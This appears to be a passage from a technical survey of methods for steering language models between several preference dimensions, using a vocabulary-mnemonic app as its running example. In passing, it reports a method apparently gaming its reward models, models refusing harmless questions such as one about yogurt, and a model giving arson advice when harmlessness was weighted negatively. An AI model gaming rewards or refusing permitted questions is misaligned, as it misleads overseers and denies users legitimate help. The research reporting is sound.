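An adjustable model has a pair of average scores for each setting, so comparing two such models means comparing two sets of points. The usual measure is hypervolume, which is an area in two dimensions. Each point forms a rectangle with a reference point that is worse on both dimensions, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together.

Suppose a model has three settings whose average scores for simplicity and imageability match those of mnemonics A (0.9 and 0.2), B (0.4 and 0.9) and C (0.6 and 0.5). The reference point is zero on both. B's rectangle has an area of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. C's rectangle adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, beyond B's, and A's adds 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, beyond both. The hypervolume is the total area, 0.52. A fourth setting with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would add nothing, because its rectangle lies inside C's.

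The result depends on the reference point, so figures from different papers are not comparable. Moving the reference point to 0.3 and 0.1 reduces the total to 0.19 and raises the share that would disappear without C from 12% to 32%. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst scores of all the methods they compare, so adding one poor method can change every method's hypervolume.

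A model can have a large hypervolume without offering a real choice. One that scored 0.75 on both dimensions at every setting would have a hypervolume of 0.56, higher than the adjustable model's. Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which point, so it would be the same if the slider worked backwards. Researchers therefore also report the average weighted score at the weights the user asked for. With weights on simplicity of 1, 0.5 and 0, the three settings score 0.9 (A), 0.55 (C) and 0.9 (B), an average of 0.78. If the slider worked backwards, the average would be 0.38.

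### Averaging the models' parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one expert model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged their parameters:

$$\theta(w) = w_1 \theta_1 + \dots + w_K \theta_K$$

The averaged model is the same size as one expert and takes no more compute to run. This works surprisingly well given that neural networks are not linear, so averaging the parameters of two good models could produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues attribute the result to fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model, which keeps the experts' parameters close together. However the two experts are weighted, each reward for the averaged model is then at least as high as the average of the experts' rewards with the same weights. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

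In tests on summaries, averaging the models from two training runs worked almost as well as training a separate model for each weighting. The score was the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. On news stories, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, to show how averaging can go wrong. The rewards are

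$$r_1 = -(a-1)^2 - (b-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(a-3)^2 - 4(b+1)^2$$

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these two points gives (2, 0), where the mean of the two rewards is −3.5. The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), where the mean is −2.6. It is closer to the second reward's peak because that reward falls more steeply as $b$ moves away from the peak, a difference that averaging the two points ignores.

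Their remedy is to train each expert on a mixture of rewards. With mixtures of 60% and 40%, the two experts end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average is (2, −0.58), very close to the best point. The developer must then convert the learner's weights into shares of the experts. If one expert learned from 70% simplicity and 30% imageability, and the other from the reverse, a learner who wants 60% simplicity needs 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second. A learner who wants 90% simplicity needs 150% of the first and −50% of the second. This mixture lies outside the range between the two experts, so results within that range don't show how the model will behave.

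Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the judging. Lee and colleagues found that the Bone Soups front collapsed for some mixtures, especially 60% and 40%, so a developer also has to test the mixture.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each dimension. One learns from the original preference pairs and the other from the same pairs with winner and loser swapped. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, and the developer adds these vectors to the base model in any amount:

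$$\phi_k = \theta_k^{+} - \theta_k^{-}, \qquad \theta = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \eta_1 \phi_1 + \dots + \eta_K \phi_K$$

The amounts $\eta_k$ need not sum to one and can be negative. A vector from both models raised the scores more than the shift from the positive model alone, perhaps partly because it took a larger step. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two helpfulness shifts had a cosine similarity of −0.71 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). If they were equally large, subtracting one from the other would give a vector about 1.85 times as long as either.

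On the same Llama model, training with preference vectors took 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 31 for Rewarded Soups. Human raters preferred the preference-vector model's answers to its rivals' 78% of the time for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, while Rewarded Soups won 38% and 59%. The preference-vector model also refused 10% of harmless questions, compared with 19% for Rewarded Soups. But the shorter training time and lower refusal rate are due in large part to DPO, which Liang and colleagues used instead of reinforcement learning. When they built the vectors with reinforcement learning, the model refused 70% of harmless questions.

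Preference vectors are attractive mainly because a developer can add a dimension later. Liang and colleagues added vectors for emotional support and honesty to a smaller model that already had vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness. All four scores stayed above the base model's, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. Adding only the emotional support vector lowered honesty below the base model's score. An app's developer could add a vector for funny mnemonics in the same way, but would have to check that the keywords stayed simple.

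### Mixing predictions during writing

Averaging parameters has no general guarantee. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best policy for a weighted sum need not be among the averages of the experts at all. Their alternative, multi-objective decoding, combines the experts' probabilities instead. It relies on the result behind DPO that the best policy for reward $r_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. Raising each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

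$$\pi_1^{w_1} \cdots \pi_K^{w_K} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,w_1 + \dots + w_K}\, e^{(w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$$

because the weights sum to one. This is exactly the best policy for the weighted total $R$, provided that every expert is optimal for its own reward and has the same $\beta$ and starting model.

This holds for the three mnemonics. If the starting model writes each equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the simplicity expert writes A 94.6% of the time, B 0.6% and C 4.7%. The imageability expert writes A 0.1% of the time, B 98.1% and C 1.8%. Multiplying the square roots of the two experts' probabilities for each mnemonic and rescaling gives 21% for A, 58% for B and 21% for C, the same as training on equal weights. Averaging the experts' probabilities would give C only 3%, because each expert strongly prefers a different mnemonic.

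The equation applies to whole outputs, but a language model writes one token at a time. To sample exactly from the product, it would have to add up the product over every possible continuation before choosing each token. Multi-objective decoding instead multiplies the experts' probabilities for the next token only, picks the token with the highest product, and repeats.

This shortcut doesn't account for disagreements between experts that come later in the mnemonic. Suppose two experts each start with keyword 1 or keyword 2 equally often. After keyword 1, the first expert writes explanation P 99% of the time and the second writes explanation Q 99% of the time. After keyword 2, both always write explanation R. With equal weights, the product over whole mnemonics gives R a probability of 83% and P and Q about 8% each. Sampling from the product token by token chooses each keyword half the time,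 so R gets 50% and P and Q get 25% each.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same problem in GPT-2, an old, small model. They multiplied its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who also write. The token-by-token product gave "Carl Sagan" less probability than the product over whole outputs did, and gave more to "a great guy", which starts with words that suit both prompts. They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-output product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

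A sampling method can correct the error by generating many partial outputs in parallel, weighting them by how well they match the product, and copying the promising ones. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that leaving out the weights made the approximation significantly worse in every domain tested. But running many partial mnemonics through several models for each flashcard would take a lot of computation.

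The shortcut can still work well when the experts are similar. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, Shi and colleagues' method achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging. For harmlessness and humour, it did worse than separate training at each weighting. The experts need to share only a vocabulary, so their sizes can differ. A mixture of one 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models solved 45% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. However, every expert has to run for every token.

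Mixing can also reverse a dimension. When Shi and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness above one and made the weight on harmlessness negative, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. A developer who lets users set weights therefore has to limit the range, particularly for safety.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

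A single model can also learn to respond to different preference weights. Rewards-in-Context (Yang et al., 2024) takes a similar approach with target scores. It states a target for each dimension in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on outputs labelled with the scores they achieved. Panacea (Zhong et al., 2024) puts the preference weights into small matrices added to each layer of the model and trains it on many weightings. A later method, MO-ODPO, states the weights in the prompt. It generates two outputs from the model for a randomly chosen weighting, then trains the model on them with DPO.

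A model can ignore the weights in its prompt, or barely react to them. Xie, Ban and colleagues, whose method MI-EPO keeps a separate winner for each dimension, found that rewards under different weightings overlapped heavily when they trained a model with MO-ODPO. MI-EPO therefore adds a second loss. If the model wrote $y$ for weights $w$, and $w'$ is another random weighting, this loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta_w \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, w)} - \beta_w \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, w')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, w')}\right)$$

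The loss looks like DPO's, but it compares two weightings for one output instead of two outputs for one prompt. Training changes only the second term, so it makes the model less likely to write $y$ when the prompt contains the wrong weights.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, MI-EPO reached a hypervolume of 2.70, compared with 1.54 for MO-ODPO, and roughly halved the spread of rewards within each weighting. With humour as a third dimension, hypervolume rose from 3.12 to 5.84. But the extra loss is based on the assumption that different weights should lead to different outputs. Mnemonic A has the highest total for every simplicity weight above 0.58, so a model should favour it at both 0.7 and 0.9. MI-EPO would still push the model towards different outputs at those two weights.

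### MAESTRO and the choice of weightings

When a model is trained on many weightings, the results depend on which ones are used. Researchers usually draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two dimensions has two parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If both are 1, every weighting is equally likely. Larger values favour balanced weightings, and values below 1 favour the extremes. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed choices and found that setting both parameters to 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

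Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. Each prompt starts with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each dimension and an instruction to follow the weights. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the rewards with those weights. Meanwhile an adversary, which is an update rule rather than a second language model, shifts the distribution towards the weightings with the lowest weighted scores:

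$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

For each update, the adversary draws eight weightings, has the model write an output for each, and calculates

$$g_k = \text{average of } (R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_{jk} - \psi(\alpha_k) + \psi(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K)\big), \qquad \alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k\, e^{-\eta g_k}$$

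Here $R_j$ is the weighted score of output $j$ and $\bar R$ is the batch average. The terms with $\psi$, the digamma function, subtract the expected value of $\log w_{jk}$, so the second bracket is positive when the weight on dimension $k$ is unusually high. If outputs with a high weight on $k$ score badly, $g_k$ is negative and $\alpha_k$ rises.

Suppose both parameters are 1 and the batch has only two outputs. The first has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores 0.4, and the second has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and scores 0.6. The second bracket for the first dimension is 0.78 for the first output and −0.61 for the second, so $g_1$ is −0.07. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, $\alpha_1$ rises to 1.007 and $\alpha_2$ falls to 0.993. Each step is tiny, but the changes add up if the same weightings keep scoring badly.

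The adversary uses scores that compare each output with the rest of the batch, so a reward with large numbers can't dominate its choices. The policy still learns from the raw rewards, so differences in scale affect its training.

However, a low score may be the best possible at that weighting, so it doesn't always mean that the model needs more practice. With the three mnemonics, the best possible total is 0.9 at either extreme and 0.65 with equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing balanced weightings even if the policy were already perfect there. Measuring the gap from the best achievable score would avoid this, but finding that score requires separate training at each weighting, which MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

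Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with LLaMA-2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant prompts from BeaverTails and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used 11 weightings for each pair of dimensions. One BeaverTails prompt asked which animals the user could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

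The table gives averages over five runs. The last column shows the weighted score at each method's worst setting for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
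| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO was clearly ahead on both assistant tasks. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups was much smaller than the variation between runs, and two other methods had better average scores at the requested weights. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness barely conflicted, so there was little trade-off to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every setting.

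Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as long as any other method compared. Rewarded Soups took 18.53 GPU-hours to train two models, and training 11 separate models took 101.94, so each model took about 9.3. MAESTRO was faster than these two methods almost entirely because it needs only one training run. Lee and colleagues also report that it performed as well as or better than the 11 separate models. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well as a shared one, so the separate models were probably not fully trained.

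The competing methods may have been at a disadvantage too. Lee and colleagues left out the final extrapolation step of Bone Soups because the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. They had to write their own version of Panacea. They also could not get MO-ODPO to produce a range of trade-offs, although it was the strongest competing method in Xie, Ban and colleagues' tests.

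MAESTRO's model learned to follow weights in a way that carried over to a new pair of preferences. When Lee and colleagues trained it on harmlessness and helpfulness but prompted it for humour and helpfulness, or the reverse, it still covered most of the front. Its scores varied over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts.

### When the judge is also the teacher

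Developers mostly compute these hypervolumes with the same reward models they used in training, so a method can score well by exploiting those models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same outputs with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned to get high scores from the original reward models rather than to improve the qualities they were meant to measure.

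The new scores also revealed a problem that affected every method. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on Anthropic's data refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The original harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals, so a hypervolume based on it would count them as progress. The new reward model penalized them. BeaverTails gives a fairer test, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is often right. Even there, the new scores come from another model rather than from people.

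### Training the experts together

The newest method combines parameter averaging with training on many weightings. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep the original model fixed and give each dimension an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. Each layer of the model then uses

$$W(w) = W_0 + c\,(w_1 B_1 A_1 + \dots + w_K B_K A_K)$$

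where $W_0$ contains the original parameters, the thin matrices $B_k$ and $A_k$ form the adapter for dimension $k$, and $c$ is a constant. The method, LambdaMix, draws a weighting, uses it to mix the adapters, and uses the same weighting to add up the rewards after standardizing each one separately. Rewarded Soups creates the intermediate models only after training, whereas LambdaMix trains them directly.

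On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for a version that stated the weights in the prompt. LambdaMix's hypervolume was 0.87, and the prompted version's was 0.78. Karouzos and Aletras also counted reversals, where raising a dimension's weight lowered its score, and found one for LambdaMix and five for the prompted version. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

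MAESTRO got a wide range from prompts, although this result might suggest that they are a weak way to convey weights. The two studies used different base models, rewards and training algorithms, and Karouzos and Aletras did not include MAESTRO in their comparison, so it is still unclear whether an adapter or a well-trained prompt gives better control.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes two dimensions. The GPU-hours come from Lee and colleagues' test on BeaverTails, and a dash marks methods they did not run.

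| Method | Models trained | Models running at once | GPU-hours | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One per weighting | 1 | 101.94 for 11 | Cost grows with every setting |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 1 | 18.53 | The average can miss the best compromise |
| Bone Soups | 2 | 1 | At least 18.78 | The front collapses for some reward mixtures |
| Preference vectors | 4 | 1 | – | Added dimensions interfere with earlier ones |
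| Multi-objective decoding | 2 | 2 | – | Favours openings that lead to disagreement |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 1 | 20.12 | Fits the quirks of its reward models |
| Panacea | 1 | 1 | 20.37 | A fixed mix of weightings can neglect hard ones |
| MI-EPO | 1 | 1 | – | Separates outputs that should be the same |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | 8.95 | Can spend effort on weightings that cannot improve |
| LambdaMix | 1, with 2 adapters | 1 | – | Its advantage depends on the base model |

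For a flashcard app with two fixed dimensions, MAESTRO or LambdaMix looks most practical, because one training run covers every slider setting. Preference vectors suit a developer who expects to add dimensions later. Multi-objective decoding is useful when good expert models already exist and she can't retrain them.

A slider may still not do what a learner expects, because all these methods except Rewards-in-Context take weights rather than target scores, and most aim for the highest weighted sum, which C rarely has. The next table shows how often an ideal policy would write each mnemonic if the starting model wrote them equally often and $\beta$ was 0.1.

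| Weight on simplicity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 87% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2% | 8% |

Most of the change happens in the middle of the slider. A learner who sets it to 0.5 would usually get B, with its vivid scene and harder keyword. She would get C, the fairly simple and fairly vivid mnemonic she might expect, only about one time in five.

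## Simplicity and imageability as training signals

A slider between simplicity and imageability is worth building only if developers can score both qualities and if mnemonics with higher scores help people learn. SMART's developers didn't train on either quality, but they proposed using both as feedback in future work after comparing the finished model's mnemonics with a human writer's.

### The gap between SMART and a human writer

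For that comparison, a postdoctoral researcher and an assistant professor, both specialists in memory, judged mnemonics for 50 words that SMART had not seen in training. Each word had one mnemonic from SMART, one from GPT-4 and one from a professional creative writer, who earned $3 per mnemonic. GPT-4's prompt contained ten of the best mnemonics from SMART's fine-tuning data.

The experts first said whether the keyword sounded like the word and whether it was simpler. They then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, imageability, and how strongly it linked the keyword to the word. The last column of the table gives the agreement between the two experts, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

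| Quality | SMART | GPT-4 | Writer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword sounds like the word | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Keyword is simpler | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Clarity | 3.10 | 3.17 | 3.64 | 0.43 |
| Strength of the link | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| Imageability | 1.91 | 2.52 | 3.38 | 0.68 |

The writer did best on every quality, but led SMART by only 0.13 points on the strength of the link, compared with 1.47 points on imageability and 24 percentage points on simplicity. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* suggests that feedback on simplicity could also improve summaries, and feedback on imageability could improve stories and advertisements.

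The paper also describes SMART's keywords as much simpler than GPT-4's, but that 9-point gap may be due to chance. With only 50 words, its margin of error is about 19 points either way. The choice of test words also matters. On another 50 words, which the team used to compare SMART with an older keyword-finding program, TransPhoner, SMART scored 0.75 for simplicity and TransPhoner scored 0.73.

The mnemonics varied widely in quality. For "kowtow", SMART generated one about a cow towing a car, which uses familiar words and is easy to picture. Its keyword for "peons" was "pions", subatomic particles that few students will have heard of. Its keyword for "affiliated" was "affiliation", which sounds similar but doesn't help a student who knows neither word.

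The paper attributes SMART's low imageability to the lack of any guidance towards vivid text. But GPT-4 had no such guidance in this test either, and it scored higher. The cause could be the base model, the website's mnemonics or the preference training. The experts did not score a version without preference training, so we don't know how that stage affected vividness. We also don't know whether the writer's mnemonics teach better than SMART's, because no students learned from the writer's.

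### Why a mental picture might help

The main argument for imageability comes from the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, which Attygalle, Kljun and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method*. In this theory, people process words and mental images through separate channels, so a student who remembers both a sentence about a cow towing a car and the scene itself has two ways to recall "kowtow". The theory also helps to explain why people remember concrete language better than abstract language, which is hard to picture.

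Research on the keyword method is mostly favourable. *WordCraft* cites a study in which learners still remembered some of their vocabulary after ten years, and a brief review improved their recall. But Attygalle and colleagues also list studies in which the method failed, including some with students with learning disorders and some on abstract terms. The method works less well for words that have no obvious keyword or are hard to picture. Many admissions-exam words, such as "sanctimony" and "moot", are abstract. In the 1975 Russian experiment, however, keywords almost closed the gap between words that were easy to picture and those that were hard to picture.

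A vivid picture also has to lead back to the right meaning. The SMART paper's example is "Ben Franklin" as a keyword for "benevolent". Many students can picture him immediately, but nothing in the picture means "kind". The paper argues that even a vivid explanation is forgettable if it is unclear or weakly linked to the word, and it ranks clarity and link strength above imageability. By that standard, the writer's large lead in imageability may matter less than it seems, since the lead in link strength was so small.

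### Measuring simplicity

A developer can measure a keyword's simplicity by how often people use it. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite scientific abstracts in plainer English. They scored each word by the natural logarithm of its frequency per billion words of Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. To score a mnemonic, the developer could subtract the score of the word to be learned from the keyword's score.

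Word frequency has its own biases as a measure of simplicity, since words such as "genus" are far more common on Wikipedia than in conversation. Alternatives include official vocabulary lists for language learners and ratings of the age at which people typically learn a word. These ratings exist for about 30,000 English words.

Readability formulas are less suitable for keywords because they depend on sentence length as well as word length. They also work poorly on ordinary text. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to measure how easily adults read English. They found that traditional formulas, commercial scoring systems and leading language models all predicted reading ease less well than the word properties psychologists use to predict reading times.

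A policy can exploit any of these measures. The keyword "be" is far more common than "benevolent" and matches the start of its spelling, but it doesn't bring kindness to mind. Wang and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for common words might write "is is is". Maximizing frequency is also the wrong goal, because replacing a keyword the student already knows with a more common one helps little. The experts' yes-or-no question therefore suits keywords better than a score with no upper limit.

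### Measuring imageability

For single words, developers can use published imageability ratings such as those in the Glasgow Norms, which cover 5,500 words. In *Exploring Automated Keyword Mnemonics Generation with Large Language Models via Overgenerate-and-Rank*, Lee, McNichols and Lan (2024) averaged such ratings over the keywords in a mnemonic. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's keywords scored 0.76 and those from a published vocabulary book scored 0.51. The researchers suggest that the book scored lower because it often uses names and letters as keywords, such as "Guy" for "beguile". The measure has a weakness too, because it would also give "Ben Franklin" a low score even though he is easy to picture.

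An average over words also ignores how the words fit together, so a list of objects would score as well as a scene containing them. *Composition and Deformance* (2023) proposes giving the whole text to an image generator, then measuring how well the pictures match the text or how much they resemble one another. These scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings of single words, but agreement varied for poems, captions and news articles.

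Lee and colleagues used a similar measure for mnemonics. They generated nine pictures for each mnemonic and scored it by the best match between picture and text. In one mnemonic, Veer's talent was so remarkable that he became a virtuoso. It scored 1.70, among the highest in their examples, but students listed it among the least useful because nothing in it suggested art or music. In another, a detective read a suspect's clean track record and had to retract his suspicion. It scored −0.11, yet students found it useful. A policy trained on this score could learn to write mnemonics that are easy to draw but don't help students learn the word.

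Asking people is safer but needs more ratings than SMART's evaluation suggests. Its two experts agreed at least as well on imageability as on simplicity, although the two agreement figures come from different scales. Learners agreed much less. When nine university students rated GPT-4's mnemonics for imageability, the average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.15, and for four English teachers it was 0.24.

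Automatic judges would cost less than human raters, but a developer should check them against human ratings. Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024), in *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, found that standard automatic measures are often inaccurate, both for how readable a simplified sentence is and for whether it keeps the original's meaning.

### What simplicity rewards do to meaning

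Several teams have trained models to simplify difficult texts, and their results suggest what could go wrong with mnemonics. Wang and colleagues first rewarded a 2-billion-parameter model only for its score on a readability formula. The model learned shortcuts, sometimes reducing an abstract to one sentence, and often left technical terms in place. The researchers then rewarded common words and short sentences separately, giving common words more weight.

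The best version lowered the reading level to about 12.5 years of schooling, compared with 15.5 for the model before reinforcement learning and about 19 for typical abstracts. A version trained on the reading-level formula reached 12.6, but mainly by shortening sentences. With the separate rewards, the model chose words that were 1.6 to 2.2 times as common.

The rewritten abstracts remained about as similar in meaning to human-written summaries as before. Wang and colleagues also read 5% of the outputs closely and report that the texts stayed accurate. But they had chosen versions of the models saved just before quality began to fall. With further training, the outputs became more readable, but their language and relevance got worse.

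Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, measured this trade-off by removing one reward at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite Wikipedia articles in four languages for learners at a chosen level. The first reward measured the share of content words at or below that level. The second used a small model to check whether the original and rewritten sentences implied each other. The third used a larger model to judge how natural the text was. All scores in the table are out of 100.

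| Rewards used | Easy words | Meaning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No naturalness reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

When either meaning or naturalness was not rewarded, the model used more easy words, but the unrewarded quality fell far below its original level. The gain in meaning from using all three rewards is less certain, because the same kind of check produced both the reward and the test score. Some errors also remained, such as a biography for beginners which said that the astronaut Judith Resnik died in the Space Shuttle Challenger "problem".

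Jeong and colleagues found that a naturalness reward proportional to the judge's score still led to unnatural text, so they penalized low scores more heavily. Before a small deduction for copying difficult words, a score of 0.9 gave a reward of 0.94, a score of 0.7 gave 0.44, and a score of 0.6 or less gave no reward. A mnemonic developer could use the same curve for the strength of the link, so that a simple keyword could not make up for a missing connection.

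Training with DPO can make simplified text lose meaning in the same way. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) had a language model write up to seven simplified versions of each text for foreign learners. An automatic complexity scorer then picked a preferred and a rejected version for DPO.

The choice of winners and losers made a large difference. For intermediate learners, one early strategy used the most complex version as the winner and the simplest as the loser. On science texts, the share of outputs at the intended level fell from 74% before training to 10%, because the model wrote texts that were too hard. When the losers included both texts that were too simple and ones that were too complex, the share recovered to 59%. Adding an equal amount of data from science articles raised it to 81%.

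The scorer rated every text that the final model wrote for beginners as being at the right level. But in a sample of 60 texts, one annotator judged the grammar of the beginners' science texts to be 0.6 of a level too hard on average. Three native speakers gave the beginners' texts between 3.1 and 3.5 out of 5 for fluency and for keeping the content, while texts for the two higher levels averaged more than 4.2. Mustakova and Sorokin acknowledge that using the same scorer for training and testing may have inflated their results.

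One original sentence explained that land in the city was so expensive that builders put houses very close together. The beginners' version, "The city is expensive. The houses are close together," loses the connection between the two facts. A mnemonic depends on this kind of connection, so rewarding simplicity throughout the explanation could remove it. Rewarding simplicity only in the keyword avoids this, although the policy could still choose a simple keyword that is hard to link to the meaning.

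### Choosing vivid text or supplying a picture

Developers can also improve mnemonics without further training by generating many and keeping the best. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 propose several sets of keywords for each word, then ranked the sets separately by imageability, similar spelling and similar meaning. They multiplied each set's three ranks and took the cube root, so a set that came first, second and fourth would tie with one that came second on all three.

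GPT-4 then wrote up to five mnemonics with the best keywords, and the team ranked them on two measures. For the first, the team hid the word and had a language model guess it, which favoured mnemonics whose context points to the right meaning. The second added up the ages at which people typically learn each word in the mnemonic, so it penalized difficult words and long sentences.

These measures could conflict. For "virtuoso", GPT-4 had also written mnemonics that mentioned a pianist or a violin. These were more closely connected to the word's meaning than the sentence about Veer, but the simplicity measure penalized their length, so they ranked lower.

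Overall, teachers and students rated the selected mnemonics higher than the vocabulary book's for imageability, coherence and usefulness. In SMART's evaluation, by contrast, the human writer had clearly beaten GPT-4. The two studies used different words, raters and writers, so neither result provides a general standard for human-written mnemonics.

Newer systems often show the learner a picture instead of relying on the text to evoke one. Attygalle and colleagues asked 32 students to learn 20 Japanese or Slovenian words by inventing a keyword and a scene for each. For half of the words, an image generator made four pictures of the scene and the student chose one. Immediately afterwards, students recalled 87% of the words with pictures and 82% of the others. A week later, they recalled 42.5% and 29.1%.

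Part of this advantage may have come from the extra attention students gave each word while choosing its picture. All the words were easy to picture, so the result may not apply to abstract vocabulary.

WordCraft, published in April 2026, guides Chinese learners of English through each step of the keyword method. Its developers wanted learners to do much of the work themselves, because people tend to remember what they produce better than what they are given. They compared WordCraft with a chatbot and ordinary flashcards in a study of 48 people, then compared learners' own cues with the system's in a study of 20. They report that WordCraft was effective and preserved the benefit of learners producing their own cues. Learners may lose that benefit when a model writes the whole mnemonic, even if the model is trained to be vivid.

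*Personalised 3D Mnemonics for Vocabulary Learning in Context* (Trajkovska, Kljun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes placing the scene on a real object that the learner sees through a headset. For *shokupan*, a Japanese word for bread, the researchers generated a 3D scene of a pan tipping a sock onto a slice of bread. The paper shows only that current tools can make such objects. The researchers placed the 3D scene on a still photograph by hand and have not yet tested whether it helps anyone learn.

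In apps that show pictures, the text mainly has to describe something an image generator can draw. A score based on generated pictures is more useful there because it measures something close to what the learner will see. Adding pictures to SMART's existing mnemonics might also take less work than training SMART to write more vivid ones.

### A proposed test of both signals

The following proposed design would test whether training on simplicity and imageability helps students remember words, as well as whether it raises the scores.

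The SMART team released its preference data, so the first step needs no new mnemonics. For each of the 472 pairs, raters could judge separately which keyword is simpler, which explanation is easier to picture, and which makes the meaning clearer. This would show how often simplicity and imageability conflict, to within about 5 percentage points, and whether the students tended to vote for simpler or more imageable mnemonics. To fill the main gap in the original evaluation, experts could also score SMART's mnemonics alongside those of the fine-tuned model without preference training, without knowing which model wrote each one.

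New training data should vary simplicity and imageability independently. For each of several hundred words, writers and models could produce four mnemonics, one for each combination of an easy or difficult keyword with a vivid or plain explanation. To measure simplicity, students using the app would say whether they already knew the keyword. To measure imageability, they would rate how easily they could picture the scene, and the app would collect several ratings per mnemonic because learners agree so little. Different students should answer the two questions so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

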